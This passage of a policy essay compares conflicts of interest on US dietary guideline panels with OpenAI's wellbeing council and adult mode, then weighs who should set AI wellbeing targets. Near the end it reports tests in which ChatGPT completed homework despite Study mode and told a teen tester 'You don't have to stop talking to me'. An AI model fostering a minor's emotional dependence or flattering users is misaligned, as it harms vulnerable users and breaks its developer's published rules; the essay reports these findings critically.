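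Kraak (2023) points out in *Examining Conflicts of Interest for Professional Service* that the study's tables, published in *Public Health Nutrition*, list 714 ties under these rules, with between 0 and 152 per member. The California Walnut Commission appears 33 times but had links with only two members. A grant for walnut research fifteen years ago is a poor reason to doubt someone's judgment about infant formula, so the total is weak evidence of how biased the committee was likely to be.

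Kraak, a nutrition researcher, makes this objection and several others. One is that the official disclosure form covers only the previous 12 months, and USDA's ethics office found that all 20 members had complied with the rules. This argument is weak because compliance doesn't show that 12 months is long enough. Kraak also objects that the Nutrition Coalition, a group critical of past official advice on fat, sponsored the study, and its executive director co-wrote it, even though the paper declared that the sponsor had no input. That is a fair criticism of a paper about conflicts of interest. Kraak also complains that the paper gives no timeframe and doesn't describe independent checking, but the paper includes both.

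Kraak even accused the researchers of defaming the committee. They replied in *Conflicts of Interest for Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee Members* (Mialon, Serodio and colleagues, 2023) that they had reported ties the members themselves had made public. Listing someone's funders doesn't accuse them of dishonesty, though a headline figure of 95% could lead readers to think it does.

A later study of the 2025 committee used narrower criteria. *Full Disclosure* (Mensendiek, Morrison and colleagues, 2023), a report from the campaign group US Right to Know, looked back five years and graded each tie by risk. For example, direct payments from a large food company counted as high risk, and a financial link with a government-industry partnership as medium. Eight members had high-risk ties, one had a medium-risk tie, four had possible conflicts and seven had none. The shorter period and higher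 threshold would have reduced the 2020 figure too, so this doesn't mean that ties halved between the two committees.

In 2023, the departments published their own disclosure for the 2025 committee for the first time. It covered one year and combined all the members' ties into a single list without the members' names. The list showed that a member had a link with the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, but not whether that member had reviewed the evidence on beef. Gordon Guyatt, an authority on medical evidence, said the disclosure fell short of basic scientific standards, according to The Nutrition Coalition's *Experts Say Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure for the USDA-HHS Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee*.

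Neither study shows that industry ties changed the advice. The 2020 committee recommended lower limits on added sugar and alcohol, which the departments rejected, and the 2025 committee recommended less red meat despite the link with the cattlemen. Industry ties are a reason to check a panel's work more carefully, but the public can do that only if it knows which members have them.

### How the departments replaced the 2025 committee's report

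USDA (2025) announced that by March 2025 the departments were reviewing the committee's report line by line under two new Secretaries, Brooke Rollins and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The departments then hired nine outside scientists to review the evidence again, and published the result on 7 January 2026, the same day as the new guidelines.

HHS and USDA's *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* lists the committee's 56 recommendations in a table and marks whether the guidelines adopted each one. The departments adopted 14 fully and 12 partly, and rejected 30. The number rejected is only a rough guide to how much the advice changed, because four of those recommendations concerned what to call foods, food groups or the recommended diet, and two concerned interactive tools. Nine were about favouring plant foods over animal foods or replacing saturated fat, and much of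 the public dispute is over those nine.

The departments set the report aside mainly because the committee had examined every question through a "health equity lens", meaning that it considered race, ethnicity, culture and income. They counted more than 170 uses of the term. In their view, scientists should first establish the best diet, and officials should deal with cost and access afterwards. They also objected that the committee consistently favoured plant-based diets and vegetable oils and recommended no clear limits on highly processed foods.

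The argument about the order of work has some merit, because whether butter causes heart attacks doesn't depend on who can afford olive oil. But reviewers do need to know whether a study's findings apply to people unlike its participants, and nutrition researchers in Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* say attention to race, culture and income is essential to public health advice. The argument also fails to explain some of the most important rejections. The departments themselves describe the committee's advice on low-fat dairy and replacing butter as longstanding, so it can't have come from an equity lens that the previous administration adopted for this edition.

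The departments also changed how much evidence they required. They treated minimally processed foods as the default and asked for strong causal evidence, ideally from randomised trials, before recommending anything that might favour processed foods. The history of trans fats is a good reason to be cautious about manufactured substitutes. But under this rule, only those who think butter is harmful, not those who think it is harmless, must produce trials. CSPI objects that the departments never justified their default, and that the rule also made it harder to advise against red meat, butter and full-fat dairy.

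### Counting the reviewers' ties

Kennedy had promised that his panel would have no conflicts of interest (Nestle, 2026, *The MAHA Dietary Guidelines III*). The departments asked the nine reviewers to disclose nutrition-related interests from the past three years and published the answers by name. Critics who read these disclosures have counted six, seven or eight reviewers with conflicts, depending mainly on what they count as a conflict.

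| What counts as a tie | Reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Money from meat or dairy groups | Brenna, Layman, Leidy, Taha | 4 |
| Also roles or shares in other food, supplement or diet companies | Those four, Bikman, Goran, Volek | 7 |
| Also advisory work on animal foods for UN agencies | Those seven, Beal | 8 |

Donald Layman, for example, reported fees from the National Cattlemen's Beef Association and the National Dairy Council, and Heather Leidy reported research grants from the beef and pork industries. Jeff Volek co-founded the diabetes company Virta Health, holds shares in it, and advises Simply Good Foods, which owns the Atkins brand. Michael Goran had advised infant formula companies but no longer did. Only Daisy Zamora reported having nothing to disclose.

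Doctors and researchers who signed a letter published by CSPI (2026) counted seven reviewers with links to food and supplement companies, which matches the second row. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a group that promotes plant-based diets, also counted seven, but a different seven. Its *New Dietary Guidelines Were Written by Authors With Strong Ties* (2026) includes Ty Beal, for his work on a UN project about livestock, and leaves out Benjamin Bikman, who reported roles with two nutrition companies. A day later the group counted eight. The National Memo's *RFK's Nutrition Guidelines Advisory Board Rife With Conflicts Of Interest* lists six, including only those with financial ties to companies that have a direct stake in the guidelines.

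Seven is the most defensible of these figures, because advising a UN agency may reveal someone's views on meat but is not an industry tie. The Physicians Committee said in its petition that eight reviewers had received research funding or other compensation from industry. The disclosures don't support that number, since both Beal and Zamora reported no financial relationships. Anyone worried specifically about the advice on meat and dairy may prefer four, which is still almost half the panel.

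By any of these counts, a larger share of the new panel had ties than of the one it replaced. Seven of its nine members (78%) had ties, compared with 45% of the 2025 committee if only high-risk and medium-risk ties are counted, or 65% if possible conflicts are included. The difference in methods should have made the new panel's share look smaller, because its members reported their own ties over three years, whereas US Right to Know searched for the committee's ties over five.

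In the report itself, the departments respond to doubts about the nine by saying that they chose the reviewers for their expertise through the ordinary contracting process, and that a specialist in research methods set the rules for including and grading studies beforehand. The National Institutes of Health then assigned two outside scientists without conflicts of interest to check each review. Such checks can catch errors, but CSPI found that most of the reviews were narrative, meaning the author chose which studies to discuss, and that many had only one author. If a summary looks reasonable, a checker may not notice what its author left out.

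The new report also didn't clearly separate reviewing evidence from making policy. Christopher Ramsden, a government scientist, compiled it with "input and revisions" from HHS and USDA, the departments that issued the guidelines. The acknowledgements don't show what the departments revised. The changes may have been trivial, but an outsider can't tell which parts of the report reflect the reviewers' judgment and which reflect the departments' preferences.

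### The attempt to have the guidelines withdrawn

On 8 January 2026 the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine petitioned the inspectors general of HHS and USDA to have the dietary guidelines withdrawn and rewritten, according to its *Physicians Committee Petitions HHS, USDA to Withdraw Dietary Guidelines* (2026). On 19 August it sued in federal court in Washington. The suit relies mainly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires advisory committees to have a charter, announce their meetings and open them to the public, keep public records and balance different points of view.

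The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine alleges that the nine reviewers were a "secret panel" that did none of this. The group says in *Physicians Sue Government to Withdraw Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026) that they produced a 90-page report and a 418-page appendix in three months. By comparison, the 2025 committee held seven public meetings over nearly two years, according to Wallace's *Physicians group sues USDA, HHS over Dietary Guidelines* (2026). Neither the USDA nor HHS answered Inklebarger's request for comment for *Physicians group sues USDA and HHS over Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026).

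A central question is whether the nine contractors functioned as a committee. If each gave separate advice on a separate topic, the law may not apply to them. The Physicians Committee has won a similar argument before, when a court agreed that the government had broken the same law in preparing the 2000 edition. Six of the 11 committee members for that edition allegedly had ties to the meat, dairy or egg industries. But the law governs how officials gather advice and doesn't require them to follow it. Even if the group wins, the Secretaries could appoint a new committee, hold every meeting in public and reject its recommendations again.

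Supporters of the new guidelines think the old process had already failed. *The Food Pyramid Scheme* (2026), from the Center for the American Way of Life, a conservative think tank, argues that industry money and ideology had captured the advisory committees, and cites Mialon and colleagues' figure of 95% as evidence. Its complaint about the secrecy of the appointments is reasonable. But if ties to Kellogg and General Mills discredited the 2020 committee, a smaller panel in which four of nine members had recent funding from meat or dairy groups is at least as worrying.

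### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI set up a panel with a remit much closer to a wellbeing target. An early description, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, said the experts would help the company "define and measure well-being", set priorities and design safeguards. OpenAI introduced the panel's eight members on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*. They included researchers on child development, social media and digital treatments for depression. The council would meet regularly, advise the company and question its plans. Some of its first discussions were about what wellbeing consists of. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its decisions, and it did not commit to publishing the council's advice or explaining any decision to reject it.

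Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned the company's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Altman defended the plan on grounds of liberty, writing that OpenAI was not the world's "elected moral police". He had also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

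In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode", and the members reportedly opposed it unanimously. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access to it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

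The worry about minors was partly about how accurately OpenAI could identify them. At one point its age-prediction system was misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports OpenAI's reply that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be perfect. A stricter system would wrongly block more adults, so OpenAI had to decide how many minors it would admit to avoid blocking one adult. The council could advise on that trade-off, which better engineering could reduce but not eliminate.

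OpenAI had planned to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026 but postponed it in early March, saying that other work mattered to more users. Internal concerns and technical problems also played a part. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI put the project on hold indefinitely later that month to wait for long-term research. The feature does not appear to have launched since. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI began in August to move users it identifies as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT without romantic language or implied feelings. That protection also depends on the age check, so it doesn't cover teenagers the system mistakes for adults.

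The council got the outcome it wanted, but it is hard to say how much it contributed. Staff and investors had also objected, the age check wasn't ready, and the company had other priorities. OpenAI kept working on the feature for weeks after the council's unanimous warning, which suggests that the warning alone was not enough. It may still have strengthened the position of employees who shared the concern, or made investors more nervous once the press reported it.

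Conflict-of-interest rules for panels would not have helped much here, because the company making the decision had the clearest financial interest. The dietary case has a milder version of this problem. USDA oversees the checkoff programmes, which collect compulsory fees from farmers to promote products such as beef and milk, and it also helps decide how much beef and milk to recommend.

### Disclosing ties and excluding people who have them

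Disclosure works best when it names individuals and comes early. The nine reviewers' disclosures were more informative than the pooled list for the 2025 committee, and Merrill Goozner, who criticised the panel in The National Memo, gave Kennedy credit for publishing them. But they came out on the same day as the finished guidelines, too late for anyone to object to an appointment or ask for a different reviewer on dairy. Self-reported disclosures also depend on what experts remember or choose to mention. To change that, Mensendiek and colleagues want Congress to extend to nutrition the law that requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors.

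Disclosing council members' personal ties would have made little difference at OpenAI. The members advised against a product that the company expected to make money from, so few people would have suspected them of favouring the company. Outsiders needed to see the advice itself, but they learned of it only because somebody told a newspaper.

If the departments had followed Mensendiek and colleagues and refused to appoint anyone with high-risk ties, the 2025 dietary committee would have lost eight of its 20 members. Excluding everyone with an industry tie from the new panel would have left only Beal and Zamora.

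One objection to excluding experts with strong industry ties is that the panel would lose expertise. As Kraak says, academics need funding for successful careers, and companies pay for much of the research on subjects such as infant formula. Yet 11 members of the 2025 committee had no conflicts or only possible ones, so the departments could evidently find many qualified people without strong ties. Where they can't, an expert with ties could answer the panel's questions and check its facts but leave the grading of the evidence to others. The panel would keep most of the expert's knowledge, though it might miss something that only a specialist would notice in discussion.

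The Institute of Medicine's standards for clinical guidelines are less strict, allowing people with conflicts to make up a minority of a panel. The 2025 committee would have met that standard, since nine of its 20 members had conflicts, but the new panel would have failed, with conflicts among seven of its nine. Limiting conflicted members to a minority depends, however, on the panel judging the evidence together. If one person writes the only review of dairy fat, the other eight can't easily correct that person's bias, however independent they are. Panels with single-author reviews also need a rule that nobody writes about a product whose makers have recently paid them.

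None of this would have changed the advice to OpenAI, unless members had ties that nobody has reported. A strict rule might even have kept a useful member, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, off the council because she co-founded a company that makes digital games for mental health. That is a reason for her to step aside if OpenAI asks which mental health products ChatGPT should recommend, but it hardly disqualifies her from judging whether a chatbot's erotic messages could make people dependent on it.

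### Strong opinions without industry money

Newton, Lloyd-Williams and colleagues (2016) note in *Food for thought?* that relationships, career interests and ideology can create conflicts of interest, as money can. Kraak mentions "white hat" bias, in which researchers mislead people in pursuit of a good cause. The departments that objected to the equity lens were essentially accusing the committee of ideological bias, and their critics could say the same of reviewers who have spent years promoting low-carbohydrate diets. The Physicians Committee also has strong opinions about food.

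This objection shows that excluding people with industry money can't make a panel neutral, but it doesn't show that money should be treated like any other influence. Nutritionists can give up beef industry grants and remain experts, but they will still have opinions about beef. Funding also tends to favor one side, because a trade body has little reason to pay scientists who expect its product to be harmful. Opinions are easier to balance, because a panel can include people who disagree and have them settle how to grade studies before they see the results.

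If Kennedy and Rollins thought the 2025 committee leaned towards plants, they could have asked several of its members to re-examine the disputed questions with an equal number of critics. The two groups might still have disagreed about butter, but a joint report could have shown whether they disagreed about what the trials found or about how much evidence they needed. Officials would have learned more from that than from two separate reports with opposite leanings. A council on wellbeing would benefit from the same mixture. OpenAI could appoint both someone who fears emotional dependence and someone who thinks companies interfere too much in adults' private lives.

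### Earlier scrutiny and an answer to each recommendation

In 2017, at Congress's request, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, recommended changes to the whole process. They wanted an outside body to help review nominees, and a publicly available policy for handling financial and non-financial biases. They also wanted the departments to publish a provisional list of members, with short biographies and known conflicts, and invite comments before appointing them. In 2018 USDA told Congress that the departments had decided not to publish such details because of privacy. The departments didn't publish a provisional list for the 2025 committee either, according to CSPI's *Groups urge disclosure of potential financial conflicts*.

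The privacy argument is weak, since most of these scientists already disclose the same ties when they publish in journals. A comment period would have mattered most for the nine reviewers. Journalists and rival scientists would have noticed the beef and dairy funding before the work began, and Kennedy would have had to defend or change the appointments soon after he made his promise. A comment period would have done less to prevent the dispute about health equity. The previous administration chose that approach for the committee, so critics needed a chance to challenge the committee's instructions as well as its members.

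Separating the evidence review from the drafting, as the usual process does, would have addressed a different weakness in the 2026 report. If HHS and USDA had followed that process, they could have sent the nine reviewers comments, but the reviewers would have had the final say over their text, and the comments would have been on record. At OpenAI, separation could have meant asking an outside laboratory to measure how often the age check failed. The council would then have had an independent figure, although the company could still have decided that the figure was acceptable.

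Separation makes it easier to see who decided what, but it also helps policy drafters put the evidence aside. Requiring them to explain each rejected recommendation would partly make up for that. In 2020 the departments published their reasons for rejecting two of the committee's recommendations, according to CSPI. In 2026 they criticised some of the committee's proposals in general terms, for example calling the new order of protein foods symbolic, but the table of 56 recommendations contains only ticks. Explaining every full or partial rejection would have taken 42 short answers, a small addition to a 418-page appendix.

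The answers would have shown several kinds of disagreement that the ticks don't distinguish. The departments may have rejected the advice on smaller packages in shops because they thought it didn't belong in dietary guidelines. They rejected the advice to replace butter with vegetable oil because they read the evidence differently or wanted more of it. Scientists can test claims about the evidence, but what the guidelines should cover is a question for voters and Congress. An official could still write 42 evasive answers, but evasions about specific foods are easier to expose than a general complaint about a lens.

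OpenAI could adopt the same duty without giving its council a veto. If it worried that publishing the advice would make members less frank or reveal unreleased products, it could wait until it had launched or dropped a product and then publish a summary without names. For the adult mode, a useful answer in January would have stated the error rate OpenAI would accept in its age check and the evidence of emotional dependence that would make it cancel the feature. The council could then have judged in March whether the company had paused because of those risks or because it was busy with something else.

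## Who could hold the authority to set the target

If OpenAI had to respond publicly to its council, outsiders would understand its decisions better, but OpenAI would still make them. Individual users, governments, a representative sample of the public, or many competing bodies could set the target instead. People who disagree about what a good life is will probably also disagree about which of these would choose well, so they need a way to judge a decision-maker that doesn't depend on whether they like its decisions.

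In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions for how American health insurers decide which treatments they won't pay for. The insurer must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. Those reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, such as how well a treatment works for its cost. Patients must be able to appeal, and the insurer must revise a decision when new evidence or arguments call for it. Somebody must also enforce these rules. A patient who is refused may still think the insurer was wrong, but they know its reasons and how to challenge them.

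### The developer

The developer could set the target, since a default has to exist before the first user arrives and the developer knows best what training can achieve. The developer can also withdraw a bad update within days. OpenAI says that publishing its Model Spec gives outsiders a reference point for criticising its approach.

The Model Spec's section on users under 18, which OpenAI updated for the launch of ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, shows how a developer can use this authority. Under this section, models should not present themselves as a young user's friend, suggest that they have feelings for the user, or help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted carer. This wellbeing target is unusually specific, and OpenAI published it ten weeks before New York's governor signed a law with similar aims.

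OpenAI earns money from the people whose wellbeing it defines, and they did not elect it. Laukkonen and colleagues call this a democratic deficit, in which a handful of scientists settle contested values for everyone. Few people would let a cereal maker decide what counts as a healthy breakfast, even though it chooses its own recipe.

Developers can answer that dissatisfied users are free to leave, but this mainly protects users from problems they notice, such as constant flattery, and only if they find a rival without them. Slow harms are hard to notice from inside a conversation. Leaving also means giving up an assistant that remembers months of conversation, and the rival may well have the same commercial reasons to keep people talking.

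### The individual user

The case for letting users decide is that they usually know their own aims better than a company does and have to live with the results. Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer an opt-in wellbeing mode that lets users choose one of three roles for the assistant. A *concierge* does what the user asks, a *collaborator* thinks the problem through with them, and a *coach* challenges them.

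If the user with the uncertain romance asked why the other person hadn't answered a text, a concierge would list some likely reasons. A collaborator would help the user weigh those reasons against what that person had said before. A coach might point out that this was the fifth such question that week and ask what the user was hoping to hear. The coach would have to explain its challenge briefly, citing the evidence or the user's stated goals. The user could overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

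In this mode, the assistant would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. It would start by slowing down, naming the pattern and asking whether the user wanted a different role. It would press harder or suggest outside help only if things got worse.

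Critics of such modes worry about *paternalism*, overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. Anderson and colleagues accept that the danger is real and rely on choice, transparency and the right to override to limit it. These safeguards largely answer the complaint when the user has deliberately chosen a coach. But people are most likely to override the mode at the moments it was meant for, so someone who picks a coach on Sunday may switch to a concierge at midnight on Tuesday.

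ChatGPT's Study mode, which guides students with hints instead of giving them answers, shows how weak an easily reversed choice can be. Parents can set Study Hours, during which a teenager's new chats start in this mode. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that tested the feature, calls Study Hours "a default, not a lock" because a student could leave the mode by deleting one word from the message box. ChatGPT then completed every assignment. In 80 runs with Study mode off, reminders about it appeared in 91%, but ChatGPT did the homework in all of them.

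A compromise would be to let users decide in advance how hard it should be to change their minds. The Sunday user could ask for any switch to take effect the next morning, much as some gamblers ask casinos to bar them. Because users would choose the delay themselves, it would involve little paternalism, though it would need exceptions for emergencies. It would suit an assistant that coaches an adult better than one that helps a teenager with homework, where parent and child may want different things.

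Users who never choose will get whatever the company chose for them. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. They reported in 2001 that participation rose from under half to 86%, and that most of those enrolled kept the contribution rate the company had picked. To use invented numbers, if 5% of a billion users would turn on a wellbeing mode themselves, but 85% would stay in it if it were already on, the default would decide what 800 million people get. Making the mode opt-in would deny most of them a benefit if it works, but would protect them if it's harmful.

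Labels also affect what people choose. In a 2017 experiment in a university cafeteria, Bradley Turnwald and colleagues gave the same vegetables different names on different days. About 25% more people took them under an indulgent name than under a plain one, and 41% more than under a name that presented them as healthy because of what they lacked. Similarly, a mode called "coach" may attract people who would avoid an identical one called "wellbeing mode". Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can all steer users, and they want someone to audit these choices. A company could randomly assign users different mode names and starting modes, then publish how much the users' choices differed. If most people keep whichever mode they start with, it would be misleading to say that users set the target.

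### The state

Governments can make rules that bind every company, and in a democracy voters can remove the people who wrote them. Governments already protect children from products that children can't judge. Several have made rules about companion chatbots, which maintain a humanlike relationship with the user.

| Rules | What they require | Who they protect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
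| China's measures on humanlike AI | No inducing emotional dependence; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and older people | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| New York's earlier companion law | A protocol for suicidal users; reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Everyone | In force |
| New York's S9051B | A ban on a dozen features, including flattery | Under-18s | Starts 1 January 2027 |
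| Laws in nine other US states | Disclosure and crisis protocols; most add protections for minors | Everyone, minors especially | Start in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | No manipulation that causes significant harm; chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Everyone | Ban since February 2025, disclosure since August 2026 |

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) also lists laws already in force in California and Hawaii. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and Congress has done little, so the United States has national dietary guidelines but no national guidance on what a chatbot should do for a lonely user. The EU's AI Act has no separate rules for companion chatbots, but European regulators can use other laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million under privacy law, partly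 because the company had no effective age check.

China's rules come closest to a full wellbeing target. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not cater excessively to users, damage their real relationships or design a service to replace human contact. If someone shows signs of dependence, the company must remind them that they are talking to an AI and tell them after every two hours of continuous use how long they have been using it. The rules exclude work assistants, educational services and general question answering. The highest fine is about $30,000, compared with up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice under the EU's AI Act, but Chinese officials can also order a company to stop the service.

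The same rules forbid content that violates "socialist core values" and require companies to choose training data that comply with those values. A single regulation therefore covers both users' loneliness and their loyalty to the state. The main danger of letting a government define what is good for people is that it can count obedience as part of a good life, and citizens who disagree can't switch to another government.

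Democratic governments can reduce the danger by banning specific harms and leaving the rest of the target to others. Laukkonen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that AI in liberal democracies should preserve freedom of choice and dignity without enforcing one conception of the good. But even a ban on specific harms requires judgments about wellbeing. New York's new law forbids an AI companion from using flattery or sycophancy with a minor, or from presenting outputs as its own opinions, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. If a 15-year-old shares a first short story with a companion, an officer enforcing the law will have to decide whether the companion's praise is encouragement or flattery.

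Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum raises this problem in Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, noting that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. Sepe (2026), *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, had earlier argued on behalf of a technology trade association that vague and subjective definitions would discourage useful AI for young people, and that the law should cover only those under 13. Lowering the age limit wouldn't clarify terms such as "flattery", but the Act has a section on rulemaking, so officials could clarify them with worked examples.

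American legislators have mostly confined their stricter rules to children, where paternalism is least controversial. Mill exempted children from his argument for liberty. China's rules on dependence also cover adults, and Just Security argues that the United States should treat emotional dependency as a risk at every age. The trials give this view some support, since adults in Kirk and colleagues' study grew attached to warm chatbots, but on average their emotional health was no worse. Modest evidence could justify a reminder every two hours, which barely inconveniences an adult, but a ban on warm chatbots for adults would need much stronger evidence.

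Protecting children but not adults requires knowing who is a child. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, makes companies either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). Age estimation may not be reliable enough to do this. Common Sense Media's testers registered several ChatGPT accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about middle school, puberty and summer camp. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to its teen version, even when the testers said they were 13. A company whose system fails like this has to check identity documents or give adults the protections meant for minors.

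### A representative public

A developer can ask ordinary people directly instead of asking officials. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues start from the view that developers should not alone decide how language models behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited about 1,000 Americans who were roughly representative of the population. Participants used the online platform Polis to propose principles for an AI and vote on one another's. They cast more than 38,000 votes on over 1,100 statements.

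The researchers combined the statements with broad support into a public constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. The experiment showed that a developer can train a model on principles chosen by public vote without lowering its scores on these tests.

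However, the method selects for agreement, because participants fell into two main groups and a statement needed support from both. The researchers left out one statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Whoever sets a wellbeing target still has to decide how to balance the two, because an assistant advising someone on whether to move away from an ailing parent has to give some weight to each.

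OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and could read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Their rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience.

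The 80% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of public support. If OpenAI compared responses two at a time, guessing would have produced 50% agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Participants could write their own criteria for a good response, but OpenAI didn't show these to anyone else, so nobody could be persuaded by another person's idea.

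Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. Laukkonen and colleagues report that the company rejected proposals for custom political content and erotica because of the risks. OpenAI's caution was reasonable. It worried that permissive rules could enable large-scale political manipulation, which participants judging one response at a time had no reason to consider. They had also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance.

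Seven weeks later, Sam Altman announced the adult mode anyway. Those participants were going to get what they wanted because the chief executive had decided it, not because they had asked, but OpenAI then put the mode on hold. The survey informed the company but gave the public no authority over it, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes that would sit higher in its hierarchy of rules.

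Even a survey with real power would measure the opinions of small groups imprecisely. A random sample of 1,000 measures the opinion of a whole population to within about 3 percentage points. If 2% of the population has recently been suicidal, the sample will include only about 20 such people, who may have the most at stake, and the margin of error for their opinions will be about 22 points. Opinions also change often, sometimes from one day to the next, according to many of the teams that OpenAI had earlier funded to experiment with democratic input.

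Longer deliberation could deal with some of this. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 members spent five weekends hearing evidence and arguments about abortion, and their recommendations led to a referendum in 2018. A similar assembly could consider how many evenings of reassurance from a chatbot are too many, and hear from people who have depended on one. To have authority as well as good information, it would need something like the Irish referendum, or at least a developer's advance promise to adopt its conclusions or explain publicly why it wouldn't.

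### Many competing bodies

Laukkonen and colleagues think it is a mistake for any single authority to set the target. They accept that central control may work for safety, because people largely agree about disasters. But what makes a life go well depends on local knowledge and personal trade-offs, so they expect any central attempt to define it to become paternalist or authoritarian. They want developers to supply capable models that are easy to steer, and other organisations to supply the values.

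Under this plan, customers would buy alignment as a service. A parent might get a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and another user might download a module from a free speech group. Professional bodies or local communities could write their own norms, and members who disagreed could leave with a modified copy. Governments could set broad outcomes and license competing private regulators to check whether AI systems achieved them. Auditors would test whether a package matched its advertised values.

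Researchers have built some of the tools, including a small model that applies whatever content policy a community writes. But Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that few such institutions have been tried at scale in AI. There are older examples of competing standards in food, and they support different conclusions.

In 2009 several large American food companies launched Smart Choices, a green tick for healthier products. The companies had helped write a standard that their own products could meet, and Froot Loops, a breakfast cereal about 41% sugar by weight, qualified. The tick let shoppers feel better about something they already liked, and reduced-fat biscuits sold in the 1990s for much the same reason. The companies suspended the programme in October 2009, after the Food and Drug Administration said it would examine such labels.

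The law professor Timothy Lytton argued in a 2013 book that kosher certification is reliable, although fraud had been common a century earlier. Hundreds of private agencies certify that food meets Jewish dietary law, and manufacturers pay them, which could encourage leniency. But observant customers care a great deal about mistakes, and a careless agency can quickly lose its reputation. Agencies also rely on one another's certificates for ingredients, so they have a reason to check each other's work.

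A market in wellbeing modes would resemble Smart Choices more than kosher food in that failures would be hard to detect. An inspector can find pork gelatine in a sweet, but a user can't easily tell that a year of pleasant conversation has left them with fewer friends, so most buyers would judge a provider by how its assistant felt to use. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, just over half of the people who tried three styles chose the sycophantic one. A single company trying to please that majority might have given everyone flattery, whereas competition could at least keep a candid option available for people who want one.

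Competition would also make capture more expensive, though not impossible. The sugar industry needed to influence only one dental institute's priorities. With fifty providers of values, a sponsor would have to pay many of them or start its own, as food companies did with Smart Choices. But if all fifty built on the same two or three models, the developers of those models could still shape every package. A charity's instructions can change how an assistant talks about homeschooling without removing a tendency to flatter that comes from training. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that product changes won't be enough if training still rewards approval.

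Licensed private regulators have a further weakness if the companies they inspect can choose them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated bonds failed. A government could prevent this by assigning regulators to companies and withdrawing licences from those that miss harm. It would then need its own measure of whether users were better off, and would have to settle many of the questions that the market was supposed to leave open.

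### How outsiders can challenge a target

Whoever sets the target will make mistakes, and outsiders can point them out only if they know what the target is. Anderson and colleagues want providers to state what each mode optimises for, whether that is engagement, immediate satisfaction or long-term outcomes. They also want regular public summaries of how often each release agrees with users and how often it challenges them, so that anyone can see whether an update has made the assistant more flattering.

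Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens shows how useful a published target can be. The group sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it, and compared the responses with OpenAI's own rules for users under 18. ChatGPT kept to the rules on romantic and sexual roleplay but often broke them on friendship. It told testers its favourite colour, and when one tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." If OpenAI hadn't published its rules, it could have said that whether these replies were acceptable was a matter of taste.

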